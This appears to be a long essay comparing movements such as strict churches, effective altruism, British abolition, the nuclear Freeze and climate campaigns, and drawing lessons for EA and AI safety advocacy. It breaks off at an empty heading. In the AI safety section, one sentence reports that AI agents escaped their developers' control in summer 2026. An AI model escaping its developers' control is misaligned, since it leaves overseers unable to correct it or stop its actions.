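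A congregation's members produce much of what they enjoy, such as the singing, the friendship and the help when someone falls ill, so each gains when the others put in more effort. Half-hearted members share the benefits and add little, which is Olson's free-rider problem inside a single group. Enthusiasm is hard to observe, but anyone can see whether a person wears odd clothes or refuses a drink. Strict rules like these drive away the people who care least. They can also make life outside the group less rewarding for those who stay, who then give the group more of their time. Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues (2013), in *Cooperation through unproductive costs*, give the example of prison gangs that demand tattoos.

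A made-up example shows how a pointless rule can help. Suppose 60 keen members each put in ten hours a month and 40 half-hearted members each put in one, for an average of 6.4 hours. Keen members each get 10 points of satisfaction per hour of average effort, or 64 points. Half-hearted members each get 2 points per hour, or about 13.

Now the group makes everyone wear a ridiculous hat, and the embarrassment takes 25 points from each wearer. The half-hearted, who are 40% of the group, leave. Average effort rises to ten hours, so each keen member gets 100 points, loses 25 to the hat, and ends up with 75, which is 11 more than before. The half-hearted won't come back, because even the improved group is worth only 20 points to them. But if the hat took away 40 points, each keen member would end up with 60, less than they had with no hat.

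*Strict vs. Lax Churches* (Everyday Sociology Blog, 2008) quotes Iannaccone as saying that potential members of strict churches must "participate fully or not at all". This screening shrinks the group at first, and *An Economic Theory of Church Strictness* notes that economic models of this kind generally predict smaller sizes for sects that demand more of their members. But committed members have more time and money for recruiting, so a strict group may later grow.

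The evidence from churches is mixed. Ferguson used a survey of more than 14,000 American congregations and found that prohibitions were linked to growth only where they suited the people a church was likely to recruit. A ban on alcohol, for instance, doesn't suit liberal Protestants, whose views on drinking barely differ from those of people with no religion. Christianity Today's *Tell Me Again* (2004) describes the work of three sociologists who attributed the growth of conservative churches to demography, mainly higher birth rates, rather than to strictness. Megachurches thrive while asking little of newcomers, which seems to contradict Iannaccone, and von der Ruhr and Daniels examine this problem in *Examining Megachurch Growth*. Christianity Today's *Southern Baptist Membership Lowest in 50 Years* (2025) reports that the Southern Baptists, whom Kelley's followers used to cite as a success,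 had lost members for 18 years in a row by 2024, even as attendance rose.

### Do pledges and jargon work like this?

Iannaccone (1992) thought his model also covered communes, political parties and other groups without a religion. Later tests haven't supported that. *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) compared 83 nineteenth-century American communes. Religious communes tended to last longer if their rules were more demanding, but secular communes didn't. *Costs do not Explain Trust among Secular Groups* (Shaver, DiVietro and colleagues, 2018) studied 11 secular groups, including four college fraternities that demanded a lot of their members. Differences in what membership demanded didn't explain differences in trust, even among the fraternities. Shaver and colleagues suspect that such demands build trust only when combined with repeated rituals and supernatural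 beliefs.

No one appears to have tested the theory on effective altruists or rationalists, but some of their customs fit it better than others. The 10% pledge is costly, but it screens members poorly because people can go to EA conferences, use the forum and apply for jobs without making it. The money also goes to strangers, so other members don't benefit directly the way a congregation benefits from a good choir.

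Diet comes closer to Iannaccone's idea. The many vegans and vegetarians in EA find it slightly awkward to eat with outsiders and easy to eat with one another. They presumably chose the diet for the animals' sake, but it could still screen for commitment. So could rationalist jargon and the habit of telling newcomers to read hundreds of pages of Yudkowsky's essays. Someone who finishes them is probably keen, but these barriers also select for free time and a liking for long essays. Rationalists also have a yearly ritual, the Secular Solstice, with songs and speeches but no gods, so their community may be a good place to test what Shaver and colleagues suspect.

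Money can undo the screening. When FTX's founders were giving large grants in 2022, people who got involved in EA could have their travel or a year's salary paid for. Like the family-planning payments that Rogers described, this probably brought in some people who cared less. By Iannaccone's reasoning, average commitment should then have fallen even as more people joined. FTX's collapse may therefore have raised average commitment among the people who stayed, though nobody has measured this.

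### Six causes of decline

The causes overlap in every case. The entries below are judgements, and a historian of any one movement might dispute some of them.

| Cause | General Semantics | Technocracy | New Atheism | Saint-Simonians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed predictions | Benefits probably smaller than promised | Collapse of the price system by 1937, then by 1940 | None that mattered | The female messiah |
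| Dependence on a leader | High | Very high | Low: several famous authors | High after 1831 |
| Schism | Institute against society, 1940s | Rival groups from 1933 | Over feminism, from 2011 | Enfantin against Bazard, 1831 |
| Scandal | None large | Scott's credentials | The argument about the lift | The trial of 1832 |
| Loss of the problem | No | Partly, through recovery and war | Yes | No |
| Absorption by others | Therapists and linguists | Partly, by supporters of the New Deal | Social justice campaigners and their opponents | Railways, banks, socialists, feminists |

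All four movements split, but the splits may not explain why they stayed small or collapsed. The Quakers also split and survived, and members often start fighting over direction because growth has already stopped. The American groups William Gamson studied did better when they avoided splits, but there too the lack of success may have caused the splits. Losing the problem a movement formed to address seems harder to survive, since even a united New Atheism would have struggled to keep an audience that had stopped worrying about the religious right.

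EA has no leader like Scott or Enfantin, which one critic, writing in 2025, counts as a strength. But it depends on donors. If Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna lost interest, many of its organisations would be in trouble within a year or two, even if many local groups were thriving. Global poverty and factory farming aren't about to disappear, so EA is less likely to lose its purpose than to be absorbed, as members move into AI work and stop using the name.

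An organisation can fail even as other people adopt its ideas. *Technocracy Movement*, an encyclopedia entry, suggests that Scott's followers probably helped prepare Americans for a larger federal role in the economy, though nothing like the one Scott wanted. The founders of Alcoholics Anonymous came out of the group that became Moral Re-Armament, which is far less well known than Alcoholics Anonymous. The same could happen to rationalism if therapists, forecasters and managers adopt the techniques that work and leave the rest.

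The Saint-Simonian case is the most uncomfortable for AI safety. The Saint-Simonians took their ideas into the industry they had hoped to guide, and many acquired a stake in it. When Louis-Napoleon overthrew the republic in December 1851, the railwaymen and bankers among them were relieved because their companies were safe. Researchers who join AI companies to make them more careful may also come to see the company's growth as part of the cause, after working there for some years and acquiring a lot of stock.

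## How did minority causes and expert warnings gain mass support?

The Fabians, the Mont Pelerin economists and the Saint-Simonians mostly tried to win over educated people. The British campaign against slavery and the campaigns against nuclear weapons and climate change also began in small circles, but each later attracted hundreds of thousands of supporters or more. Their histories show what helped an issue spread and how long it could still take to pass a law afterward.

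### Twelve men choose a target

In May 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to abolish the slave trade. British ships were then taking tens of thousands of Africans a year across the Atlantic, mostly to grow sugar in the Caribbean. Some members wanted to free everyone already enslaved there. The committee settled on ending the trade because that seemed more manageable, according to the Understanding Slavery Initiative's *The Campaign for Abolition*. Most of the slave ships left from British ports, where Parliament could stop them.

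Thomas Clarkson, who had won a Cambridge prize for an essay on slavery, became the committee's investigator. According to It Wisnae Us' *The Campaign to Abolish the Slave Trade*, he travelled more than 35,000 miles around Britain in the late 1780s and early 1790s. He questioned sailors, bought shackles and thumbscrews in Liverpool, and showed that the trade killed many of the crew as well as the captives. His supporters in Plymouth produced the most famous evidence, a plan of the captives packed between the decks of the slave ship *Brookes*, which they drew from a description given in parliamentary hearings. London campaigners soon reprinted the plan.

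Manchester started the first big wave of petitions against the slave trade, with more than 10,000 names from a town of about 50,000 people. Its committee then advertised in newspapers across the country, urging other towns to follow. Jones (1998), in *The mobilisation of public opinion against the slave trade and slavery*, finds that 93 towns, boroughs and counties petitioned for abolition in 1788. Their demands varied. Wakefield wanted regulation first and abolition "in due time", the City of London wanted only an inquiry, and a Sheffield newspaper called for the slaves' emancipation. The London committee had to advertise that it did not plan to free the slaves.

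The government responded with an inquiry, and the committee stopped encouraging petitions while it gathered witnesses. Then Sir William Dolben, an MP who had been horrified by a visit to a slave ship, proposed to limit how many people each ship could carry. The abolitionists were uneasy. James Ramsay wrote, "Regulate murder as you please, it still remains murder," and James Currie, a Liverpool doctor, feared that a small reform would use up the public's enthusiasm. Dolben's bill passed. Wakefield did not petition again, but far more places petitioned in 1792 than in 1788, so Currie's fear was mostly wrong.

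### Giving up sugar

In April 1791 the House of Commons rejected abolition by 163 votes to 88. Within months a former bookseller, William Fox, published a pamphlet urging people to stop eating sugar grown by slaves. He calculated that anyone who ate a pound of this sugar also consumed two ounces of human flesh. By the end of the year his printer had produced 70,000 copies, and Clarkson believed that 25,000 families had given up West Indian sugar.

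New Internationalist's *Anti-slavery pioneers* (2007) reports that about 300,000 people eventually joined the sugar boycott and that sugar sales fell by a third. The first figure comes from Clarkson, who had reason to estimate high. High prices may have contributed to the fall in sales, since enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had revolted in August 1791 and burned many of the world's most productive sugar plantations.

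The sugar boycott gave people who couldn't vote, and rarely signed petitions, a way to take part from home. Women usually bought the household's food, and Jones thinks they led the boycott. Children joined in too. One Shropshire boy, Panton Plymley, stopped letting anyone polish his shoes because he had heard that the polish contained sugar.

Partly because of this activity, Parliament received 519 petitions in 1792, 185 of them from Scotland. About 400,000 people signed, according to *Popular politics and British anti-slavery* (Oldfield, 1998). That was roughly 4% of the population, more than the 3.5% that some campaigners now aim for, though signing a petition takes much less effort than marching.

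### Fifteen years of "gradually"

On 2 April 1792 William Wilberforce, the abolitionists' leader in Parliament, again proposed ending the slave trade. The home secretary, Henry Dundas, said he agreed with the aim but proposed adding the word "gradually" to the motion. The Commons accepted his change by 193 votes to 125, then passed the motion by 230 to 85. Three weeks later Dundas suggested ending the trade in 1800, provided that the colonial assemblies, which slaveholders dominated, approved. The Commons chose 1796 instead, but the House of Lords put off a decision.

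Historians still argue about whether Dundas ruined the best chance of early abolition. Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, found that planters were negotiating with him within five days of the vote. Jamaica's agent in London at first reported the result as bad news, but soon noticed that the winners didn't know what to do with their victory. Tom Devine, a historian of Scotland, thinks abolition in the 1790s was "well-nigh impossible" whatever Dundas did.

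The abolitionists had powerful opponents. About 60 MPs had connections with the West Indies, twice the number of committed abolitionists. Planters and merchants spent more than £2,000 defending the trade in 1792 and 1793, double what the abolitionists spent attacking it. The king's son, the Duke of Clarence, supported them in the Lords. The Jamaica Assembly gave him a diamond star and later a silver dinner service, according to *Royal Attitudes to the Atlantic Slave Trade and Abolition* (2023).

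The war with France, which began in February 1793, made things worse. Clarkson and many of the Manchester abolitionists had welcomed the French Revolution, so a petition with many signatures from a manufacturing town now looked to ministers like the start of a British revolution. Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament* gives the example of a 1793 petition from Sheffield with 8,000 names. The revolt in Saint-Domingue also frightened MPs, who worried that talk of abolition would set off another revolt in Jamaica.

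Even so, the Commons rejected an abolition bill by only four votes in 1796. Devine's "impossible" therefore seems too strong a word for the Commons, though the Lords might well have blocked the bill. From 1793 until abolition, British ships carried more than 583,000 people into slavery.

The abolitionists succeeded after a change of government in 1806. That year they backed a ban on supplying slaves to foreign colonies, which they presented as a way to hurt France and its allies. The ban ended a large part of the British trade without a public fight over slavery. In 1807 the Commons voted by 283 to 16 to abolish the rest. Campaigners had organised nothing on the scale of their 1792 petitions. Those earlier petitions had made abolition a respectable national cause, but it passed because of friendly ministers and a clever wartime argument.

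### Freedom, with compensation for the owners

The act of 1807 did not free people already enslaved in the colonies. A national society founded in 1823 called for gradual emancipation, and for several years the government only asked the colonies to treat enslaved people less cruelly.

Enslaved people added to the pressure on the system by rebelling. Thousands rose up in Demerara, now part of Guyana, in 1823. At Christmas 1831, up to 60,000 rebelled in Jamaica, led by Samuel Sharpe, a Baptist deacon. The authorities killed or executed more than 500 of them. White mobs then destroyed Baptist and Methodist chapels, which enraged members of those churches in Britain. The revolt in Saint-Domingue had made abolition look dangerous, but by 1832 many politicians thought keeping slavery was more dangerous.

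The Reform Act of 1832 had also changed Parliament by giving seats to growing towns and abolishing many that rich patrons had controlled. Huzzey, in *A Microhistory of British Anti-Slavery Petitioning*, considers the act crucial to winning MPs' votes for emancipation. In 1833 Parliament received more than 5,000 anti-slavery petitions with about 1.3 million signatures.

That August, Parliament passed a law to free about 800,000 people. It made most of them work for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" until 1838. Parliament overcame the owners' opposition by paying them £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending, and gave the people they had enslaved nothing.

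### Did slavery stop paying?

In 1944 the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery when the West Indian economy was declining and had become less useful to British capitalism. If he was right, the petitions mattered much less than they seem to.

The timing of the decline doesn't fit the act of 1807 well. Mullen reports that nearly all historians now date it to the nineteenth century, and that sugar boomed in the 1790s. The people who organised petitions don't fit the theory either. In Plymouth, Huzzey found lawyers, doctors, drapers, clergymen and many active churchgoers, but no sugar refiners who stood to gain. Some of the town's merchants wanted more trade with the Caribbean. In 1814 one of them, Robert Fuge, signed a call for a meeting against the French slave trade, and he later sent a ship to Jamaica.

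Plymouth is one town, and Huzzey could trace only the organisers because the petitions are lost. Parliament may also have acted for different reasons than the signers did. Economic decline makes more sense as a partial explanation of 1833, when the planters were weaker and many were in debt. But it better explains why the planters accepted a payment than why more than a million people had signed petitions.

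### Private talks and radioactive milk

*Froze and reversed the nuclear arms race?* (2012) points out that small groups have protested against nuclear weapons for as long as people have thought about building them, but have only occasionally reached a larger public. Many of the first to object were physicists. Twenty-two scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957 to discuss the danger, and their successors have met regularly since.

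People attended the Pugwash conferences as individuals, not as delegates, and talked in private. An American could try out an idea on a Soviet colleague without committing either government, and both could report back to officials at home. One subject was how to tell a secret nuclear test from an earthquake, which mattered because neither country would sign a ban that the other could easily break. Pugwash won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Its achievements are hard to measure because many members also advised their governments officially.

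By the late 1950s many people had heard of strontium-90, though most had never heard of Pugwash. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test was far more powerful than its designers expected, and its fallout poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Tests also spread smaller amounts of radioactive material around the world, including strontium-90, which fell on grass, passed into cows' milk and built up in children's bones. To measure it, scientists and volunteers in St Louis eventually collected about 300,000 baby teeth. In November 1961 tens of thousands of American women left their homes and jobs for a day to protest against testing.

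In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. By the time the Senate approved it, 80 votes to 19, about 80% of Americans supported it. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both sides' leaders, so the protests weren't the only reason for the treaty. But the treaty banned exactly the tests that spread fallout. It allowed underground testing to continue, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

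The 1963 test ban treaty protected children's milk from radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race. The movement shrank once the most obvious harm was gone, and the United States did not see antinuclear protests as large as the earlier ones for nearly twenty years.

### The rise of the Freeze

The revival began in 1980, when Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, wrote a four-page proposal calling on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Peace groups had been asking the United States to stop on its own. Forsberg told them that most Americans would support a halt by both countries.

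In November 1980, a proposal for a nuclear weapons freeze won in 59 of the 62 Massachusetts towns that voted on it, including many that voted for Ronald Reagan the same day. The Freeze campaign then put its national office in St Louis rather than on the East Coast, to look less like a radical cause. Reagan unintentionally helped the campaign, because he increased military spending and some of his officials talked about winning a nuclear war.

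On 12 June 1982, between 750,000 and a million people demonstrated in New York, according to the International Disarmament Institute. That autumn, ten states voted on the Freeze, and only Arizona rejected it. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a campaign group, counts 18 million votes in the 1982 ballots, 60% of them in favour. California approved it by only 52% to 48%, although supporters there spent about $2 million on advertising.

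Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* reports that in five polls taken in 1983, an average of 72% of Americans supported a nuclear freeze and 20% opposed it. Some had supported the idea before they heard of the campaign for it. In a *Newsweek* poll in March 1982, 60% favoured a freeze, though 43% hadn't heard of the campaign.

### Why it faded so fast

By the end of 1984 the Freeze had almost disappeared from national politics. In *A Force to be Reckoned With*, a study based on White House memos, Maar blames both Congress and Reagan's staff. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution that left the American and Soviet governments to decide when and how to begin. A week later Congress authorised money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. The Senate rejected the resolution that autumn. Politicians had reason to endorse a freeze because so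 many voters liked the idea, but they could also vote for new missiles because few voters would punish them for it.

From spring 1982, the White House had a group drawn from several departments to counter the campaign, according to *The SDI*. The White House had decided not to dispute the movement's fears directly, and aides advised Reagan to agree that nuclear war was terrible and present his own policies as the way to prevent it. One unsigned memo suggested using the issue of abortion to divide the Catholic bishops, many of whom supported a freeze.

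In March 1983 Reagan went further and announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles in flight. Critics called it "Star Wars", and nobody knew whether it could work. But it offered people who feared nuclear war a different solution, one that didn't require them to trust the Soviet Union. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, which made trust even harder.

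The Freeze's loose structure also made it slow to respond, according to *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* (Peterson, 2011). Lack of public attention to nuclear war was not the problem. Nearly 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, in November 1983, but Reagan still won 49 of the 50 states a year later.

### Did it change Reagan's mind?

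In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty to destroy all their medium-range, land-based missiles. In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner gives protesters much of the credit. He notes that Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" in April 1982, soon after senators announced a freeze resolution. The next year Reagan told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev said he had absorbed the demands of antiwar groups into his own thinking. Wittner also quotes a conservative activist who complained at the time that the peace movement had "co-opted the administration".

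Other historians think Reagan needed no persuading. Peterson notes that in 1945 Reagan had belonged to a group that wanted to abolish atomic weapons, and that his military build-up continued throughout the protests. The Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan* argues that years earlier he had worked out most of what he said to the Soviets in 1984, including the need to become stronger before negotiating. Melvyn Leffler, in *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018), gives more weight to Reagan's empathy and his wish to end the arms race than to the build-up.

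Maar's memos prove that the White House worried about losing votes, but not that it changed its arms policy. The best evidence for the protesters' influence comes from before the New York rally. In 1981 Western European leaders, who faced large demonstrations against new American missiles, pressed Reagan to negotiate. He offered to cancel the missiles if the Soviets scrapped theirs. Most observers thought he had chosen terms that the Soviets were sure to refuse, and at first they did, but Gorbachev later accepted much the same deal.

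The protests probably helped bring about an offer that neither side expected to matter. Reagan didn't withdraw it because he disliked nuclear weapons, and it succeeded because Gorbachev came to power in 1985. The freeze never happened under Reagan.

### Climate change becomes a mass cause

Experts warned about climate change for decades before anyone marched about it. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that burning coal could warm the planet, and scientists advised President Lyndon Johnson about the danger in 1965. In June 1988, during a severe drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% sure the recent warming was not a natural variation.

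At first global warming was not a partisan issue in the United States. George H. W. Bush promised to tackle it in his 1988 campaign, and in 1992 he signed the United Nations climate convention, which the Senate approved with little opposition. In the late 1990s Gallup found that about half of Republicans and about half of Democrats thought global warming had already begun to have effects. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about four in ten Republicans did.

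The gap then widened further. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Democrats who called climate change a major threat to the country rose from 58% to 78% in the decade to 2022, while the share of Republicans who did so stayed at a little over 20%.

Several developments between the late 1990s and 2008 could explain the split. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 would have required the United States to cut its emissions, so climate policy now carried an economic cost. Oil and coal companies and conservative think tanks spent heavily to cast doubt on the science, although Exxon's own researchers had predicted the warming quite accurately. The best-known campaigner was Al Gore, a former Democratic vice president, and many voters seem to have taken their view from politicians they already trusted. More education didn't correct this. In 2015 Gallup found that Republicans with degrees were more likely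 than those without to think the news exaggerated the danger.

Mass protest came after the split, so it can't have started it. Several hundred thousand people marched in New York in 2014. In August 2018 Greta Thunberg, aged 15, began a school strike alone outside the Swedish parliament. In September 2019 organisers counted more than six million people worldwide in a week of strikes inspired by hers. The pandemic halted these mass gatherings a few months later.

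### What governments did about it

Some of the strongest climate laws came before the biggest protests. In 2008 the British House of Commons voted 463 to 3 for an act with binding limits on emissions. Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, though each sets its own target and nobody can punish a country that misses it.

In the United States, a bill to make companies pay for their emissions passed the House by seven votes in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. Democrats then turned to subsidies. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered hundreds of billions of dollars for clean energy and taxed hardly any emissions. No Republican voted for it. Much of the money went to Republican districts, and the law's supporters hoped this would protect it, but in 2025 a Republican Congress cut many of the subsidies.

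Subsidies in Germany, China and elsewhere created a market big enough for manufacturers to learn to make solar panels cheaply, and prices fell by about 90% in the 2010s. That change is harder to undo than a law, because people who don't care about the climate now buy panels to save money. Global emissions have still kept setting records. American emissions are nearly a fifth below their 2005 level, but much of that fall came from replacing coal with cheap natural gas, a switch companies would have made even without a climate movement.

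### What made the difference?

| | British abolition | Test ban | Nuclear freeze | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What made it vivid | The *Brookes* plan, shackles, former slaves' own accounts | Strontium-90 in milk and children's teeth | Talk of winning a nuclear war | Heatwaves, fires and floods, which also have other causes |
| Who bore the cost | Slave traders and planters, later taxpayers | Hardly anyone | Arms makers, and the whole country if the Soviets cheated | Fossil fuel companies, and most people who drive or heat a home |
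| Clear demand | End the trade, later free the slaves | Stop the tests | Both sides stop building | Cut emissions, with no agreed method |
| Time to success | 20 years for the trade, 46 for slavery | 9 years from the 1954 accident | Not adopted; a different arms treaty after 7 years | Partial, nearly 40 years after Hansen's testimony |

How long a reform took seems to depend more on how much people had to give up than on how vivid the problem was. The test ban required its supporters and their governments to give up little, and it came soonest. Cutting emissions affects almost every industry and household, and progress has been slow even though people see floods and fires on the news every year. Four cases chosen for their fame can't prove a rule, but the pattern also fits Everett Rogers's work on how practices spread.

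A clear demand helped movements gather support but did not guarantee a result. The Freeze had the simplest demand, and Congress responded with a vague resolution. Climate campaigners have disagreed for decades about carbon taxes, nuclear power and much else. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, argues in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that they still hold together because they agree on the goal of limiting warming. That agreement may be enough to bring people to a march, but a legislature has to choose a method, and climate bills have often failed at that step.

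### Effective altruism and help for strangers

Abolition is the most encouraging precedent for EA, because hundreds of thousands of people in Britain took up the cause of strangers they would never meet. But most of them gave up very little. Signing a petition was free, and the £20 million came out of general taxation. The largest sacrifice the campaign asked of the public was to boycott sugar, which is much less than giving away a tenth of a family's income.

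Fox also told his readers that they were *causing* harm whenever they sweetened their tea. In his drowning child argument, Peter Singer accuses people of failing to help, which most people think is less serious. People also find it easier to do nothing when those in need are far away.

Enslaved people also acted for themselves. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved as a boy, toured Britain with his bestselling autobiography, and rebels in Jamaica made slavery harder to defend. Among those effective altruism aims to help, chickens and people not yet born can't organise, while people in poor countries can speak for themselves but donors abroad seldom have to listen.

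Factory farming fits the abolitionist pattern better than the rest of EA's work does. Shoppers pay for the harm directly, and hidden cameras can show it to them. In 2018 about 63% of California's voters supported a ban on selling eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small spaces, a measure that EA donors helped to fund. Many of those voters had presumably been buying the cheapest eggs. A law spreads a small cost over everybody, so voters can support it without paying alone. EA could therefore win mass support for some of its aims by asking for laws, even if very few people take the pledge.

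### AI safety and harm to everyone

AI safety depends less on generosity, since its supporters, like those of the campaigns against nuclear weapons, would be protecting themselves and their children. About seven in ten Americans wanted a freeze on nuclear weapons in 1983, and about as many now say the government has done too little to regulate AI. But hardly anyone chose candidates based on the freeze, and the majority who supported it achieved little.

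Forsberg's most useful decision was to ask both the United States and the Soviet Union to halt their nuclear build-up. Opponents of AI rules warn about falling behind China much as Reagan warned about the Soviets, and a demand that applied to both the United States and China would weaken that argument. However, compliance would be harder to check than with nuclear weapons. Satellites could count missile silos, and they can find large data centres, but they can't show what is running inside.

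AI has so far produced nothing like the strontium-90 that got into milk and children's bones. The agents that escaped their developers' control in the summer of 2026 alarmed Congress, but many people instead notice their electricity bills, fake videos and the data centre down the road. The 1963 treaty dealt with fallout but left the bombs in place. A law that lowered electricity bills and banned the worst fakes could likewise satisfy much of the public while companies went on building systems they can't reliably control.

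A promise of a technical solution could also take the initiative from the AI safety movement. Reagan took it from the nuclear Freeze campaign by proposing a missile shield, though he had no working one. A president or an AI company could announce a grand programme to make AI safe by inventing better defences, and voters would have trouble judging whether it was real.

Opinion on AI may also be starting to split as opinion on the climate did. By September 2026 liberals were 17 points more likely than conservatives to worry that AI might end humanity, a lead they didn't have in 2023. In climate polls, the gap between the parties took about ten years to grow from almost nothing to more than 30 points, and it opened once acting on the issue would cost money and a partisan figure had taken up the cause. Most Republicans still want more regulation of AI, which gives campaigners a chance to pass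 a law with votes from both parties. A law passed by one party might not last long. The 2022 climate subsidies passed without Republican votes, and Republicans cut many of them back in 2025.

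## Should these movements stay selective or seek numbers?

Abolitionists and Freeze campaigners wanted as many supporters as they could find, but effective altruists have been less sure that they want a mass following. For years many EA organisers avoided mass publicity because they thought that reaching too many people too early could leave the movement smaller in the end. People in AI safety are now having a similar argument about protest, and many of them think they have little time to settle it.

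### Being known and being liked

EA discussions of this question usually start from a model in Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How valuable is movement growth?* (2015), which rates people on their *awareness* of a movement (how much they know about it) and their *inclination* towards it (how favourably they regard it, or would if they knew more). Active members are high on both. People who know a lot about the movement and dislike it are opponents, and may put others off.

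Publicity, such as a stunt that gets into the news, raises awareness of a movement. Advocacy, such as a persuasive newspaper article, reaches fewer people but makes them view the movement more favorably. If nearly everyone will support the movement once they understand it, as happened with taking lead out of consumer products, publicity brings that support sooner. If the issue will stay controversial, as abortion has, a stunt can put off people who would otherwise have joined years later.

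Cotton-Barratt imagines a movement that has 10,000 members, gains ten a day and will eventually reach a million. A controversial stunt would bring in 300 people at once, a month's growth, but permanently put off 1% of everyone who might ever join. The stunt would do more harm than good in the long run, even though 1% of the present membership is only 100 people. Reaching every later size a month early would add about 990,000 months of members' work, or 82,500 years. But once the movement stopped growing, it would have 10,000 fewer members, and so lose 10,000 years of work every year. The total loss would overtake the gain a little over eight years after growth stopped, and after twenty years it would be more than twice as large.

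This result depends on people resenting the stunt for a very long time. At ten recruits a day, the movement would need 271 years to reach a million. Even with much faster growth, most of the harm would come decades later, when few people may remember the stunt. Cotton-Barratt accepts that publicity can be the better choice if work done soon is worth much more than work done later, and many AI safety researchers believe this is true of their field.

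Goodwill matters most to a movement that recruits from the far end of the range of opinion, as EA does. Suppose inclination to join follows a bell curve across a billion people, and only the 72,000 who are at least 3.8 standard deviations above average join. If a slightly better impression of the movement lowered that threshold to 3.7, another 35,000 would join. But in a 2017 foreword, Cotton-Barratt added that larger movements take more effort to coordinate, so the ideal community for some problems may be quite small.

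### Ideas that lose their detail

People can also like or dislike something the movement never said. Kerry Vaughan's *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (2017) compares EA's ideas to the message in a game of telephone, which changes slightly with each retelling. Fidelity here means accuracy. Vaughan's main example is earning to give, the idea that some people can do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. William MacAskill needed a 15-page philosophy paper to set out the full argument, which has to consider who would otherwise have taken the job and what else the person is good at. One headline reduced it to "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

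Vaughan suggests judging a way of spreading ideas by how many ideas it can cover, how much detail it allows, whether the audience is open to changing its mind, and whether the speaker can adjust to the response. A long private conversation meets all four criteria better than a political argument on Twitter, which meets none. CEA applied this approach when it stopped seeking mass media coverage and turned to books, podcasts, conferences and local groups.

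Staying selective limits a movement's reach, since far more people see a headline than a philosophy paper. It also lets other people define the movement. *Why we're getting the fidelity model wrong*, by a campaigner who has trained more than 500 activists, accepts most of Vaughan's argument but not the conclusion that EA should stay off social media. If EA is absent, people meet only somebody else's version of it and may never look for the original. CEA has since accepted much of this view. In its 2025 strategy, it admits that EA had "let critics define us" by failing to explain or defend itself.

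Some of EA's ideas are also easier than others to simplify accurately. "Check what a charity achieves before you give" loses little in a headline, and someone who half understands it will probably do no harm. But someone who half understands longtermism could think that EA doesn't care about anyone alive today. The fidelity argument is therefore a good reason to be careful with longtermism, but it gives EA little reason to keep quiet about checking what charities achieve.

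### Billionaires or everyone else?

A blunter argument for selective recruitment is that some recruits can do far more than others. *EA is elitist. Should it stay that way?* put Bill Gates's wealth at $79 billion, about 1.8 million times the median American's $44,900. It suggested that GiveWell had probably achieved more by recruiting Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna than EA had by recruiting all its other donors. If talent and influence are also very unequal, the same reasoning favours looking for unusual people one at a time.

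In the discussion that followed, one critic replied that the top 1% of Americans earn just over a tenth of the country's after-tax income, so everyone else together could give far more. Another person answered that the top 1% own 43% of the wealth. Which figure matters depends on whether donors give from income or wealth. Neither measures the risk of relying on a few people, which EA discovered when Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed.

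*Making Effective Altruism enormous* argues that EA should grow because the problems it addresses are so large. It estimates that at most 10,000 people strongly embrace EA, and calls the movement at least a thousand times too small. Funding everything worthwhile in global poverty alone would take tens of billions of dollars a year, more than billionaires could sustain. The essay argues instead for hundreds of millions of people in ordinary jobs giving perhaps a tenth of their income. Few people pledge to give that much, so this is a distant prospect, but a much smaller change would still matter. Americans give about half a trillion dollars a year to charity. Moving 1% of that to highly effective organisations would provide $5 billion, more than double what they receive now.

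The drawback would be a looser movement. The essay proposes welcoming people who want to give to American schools but choose the schools' programmes more carefully, and banning the phrase "that's not EA". Others fear that a movement with room for everybody would lose its distinctive ideas. *Big tent effective altruism is very important* suggests avoiding this by building up separate fields without putting EA's name on them. This makes sense because some roles require more understanding than others. A donor who buys malaria nets can rely on GiveWell's research and doesn't need to have read any moral philosophy. Someone choosing between research programmes on pandemics does need to understand the arguments, so recruiting many enthusiastic beginners wouldn't fill that role.

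CEA decided in 2025 to seek growth again. It had given growth a low priority in 2024, when it cut spending by 24% and rebuilt its staff. *Stewardship*, the strategy Zachary Robinson and Oscar Howie published for CEA in March 2025, argued that growth would lead more people to apply EA's principles and would show funders and possible recruits that the movement was recovering from FTX. The second reason is weaker, since a movement can grow without deserving to. The strategy also ruled out pursuing growth regardless of the consequences and warned against a boom followed by a bust.

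So far effective altruism has grown while staying selective. CEA held its largest EA Global conference without lowering the standard for admission. It planned to expand its communications staff from one to seven during 2025, but ended the year with three. For 2026 it aimed for growth of 10 to 15%, less than in 2025, so that it could prepare for faster growth from 2027. At 15% a year, its broadest and least committed group would grow from 58,000 people to a million in about twenty years.

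### Leicht's case against a popular AI safety movement

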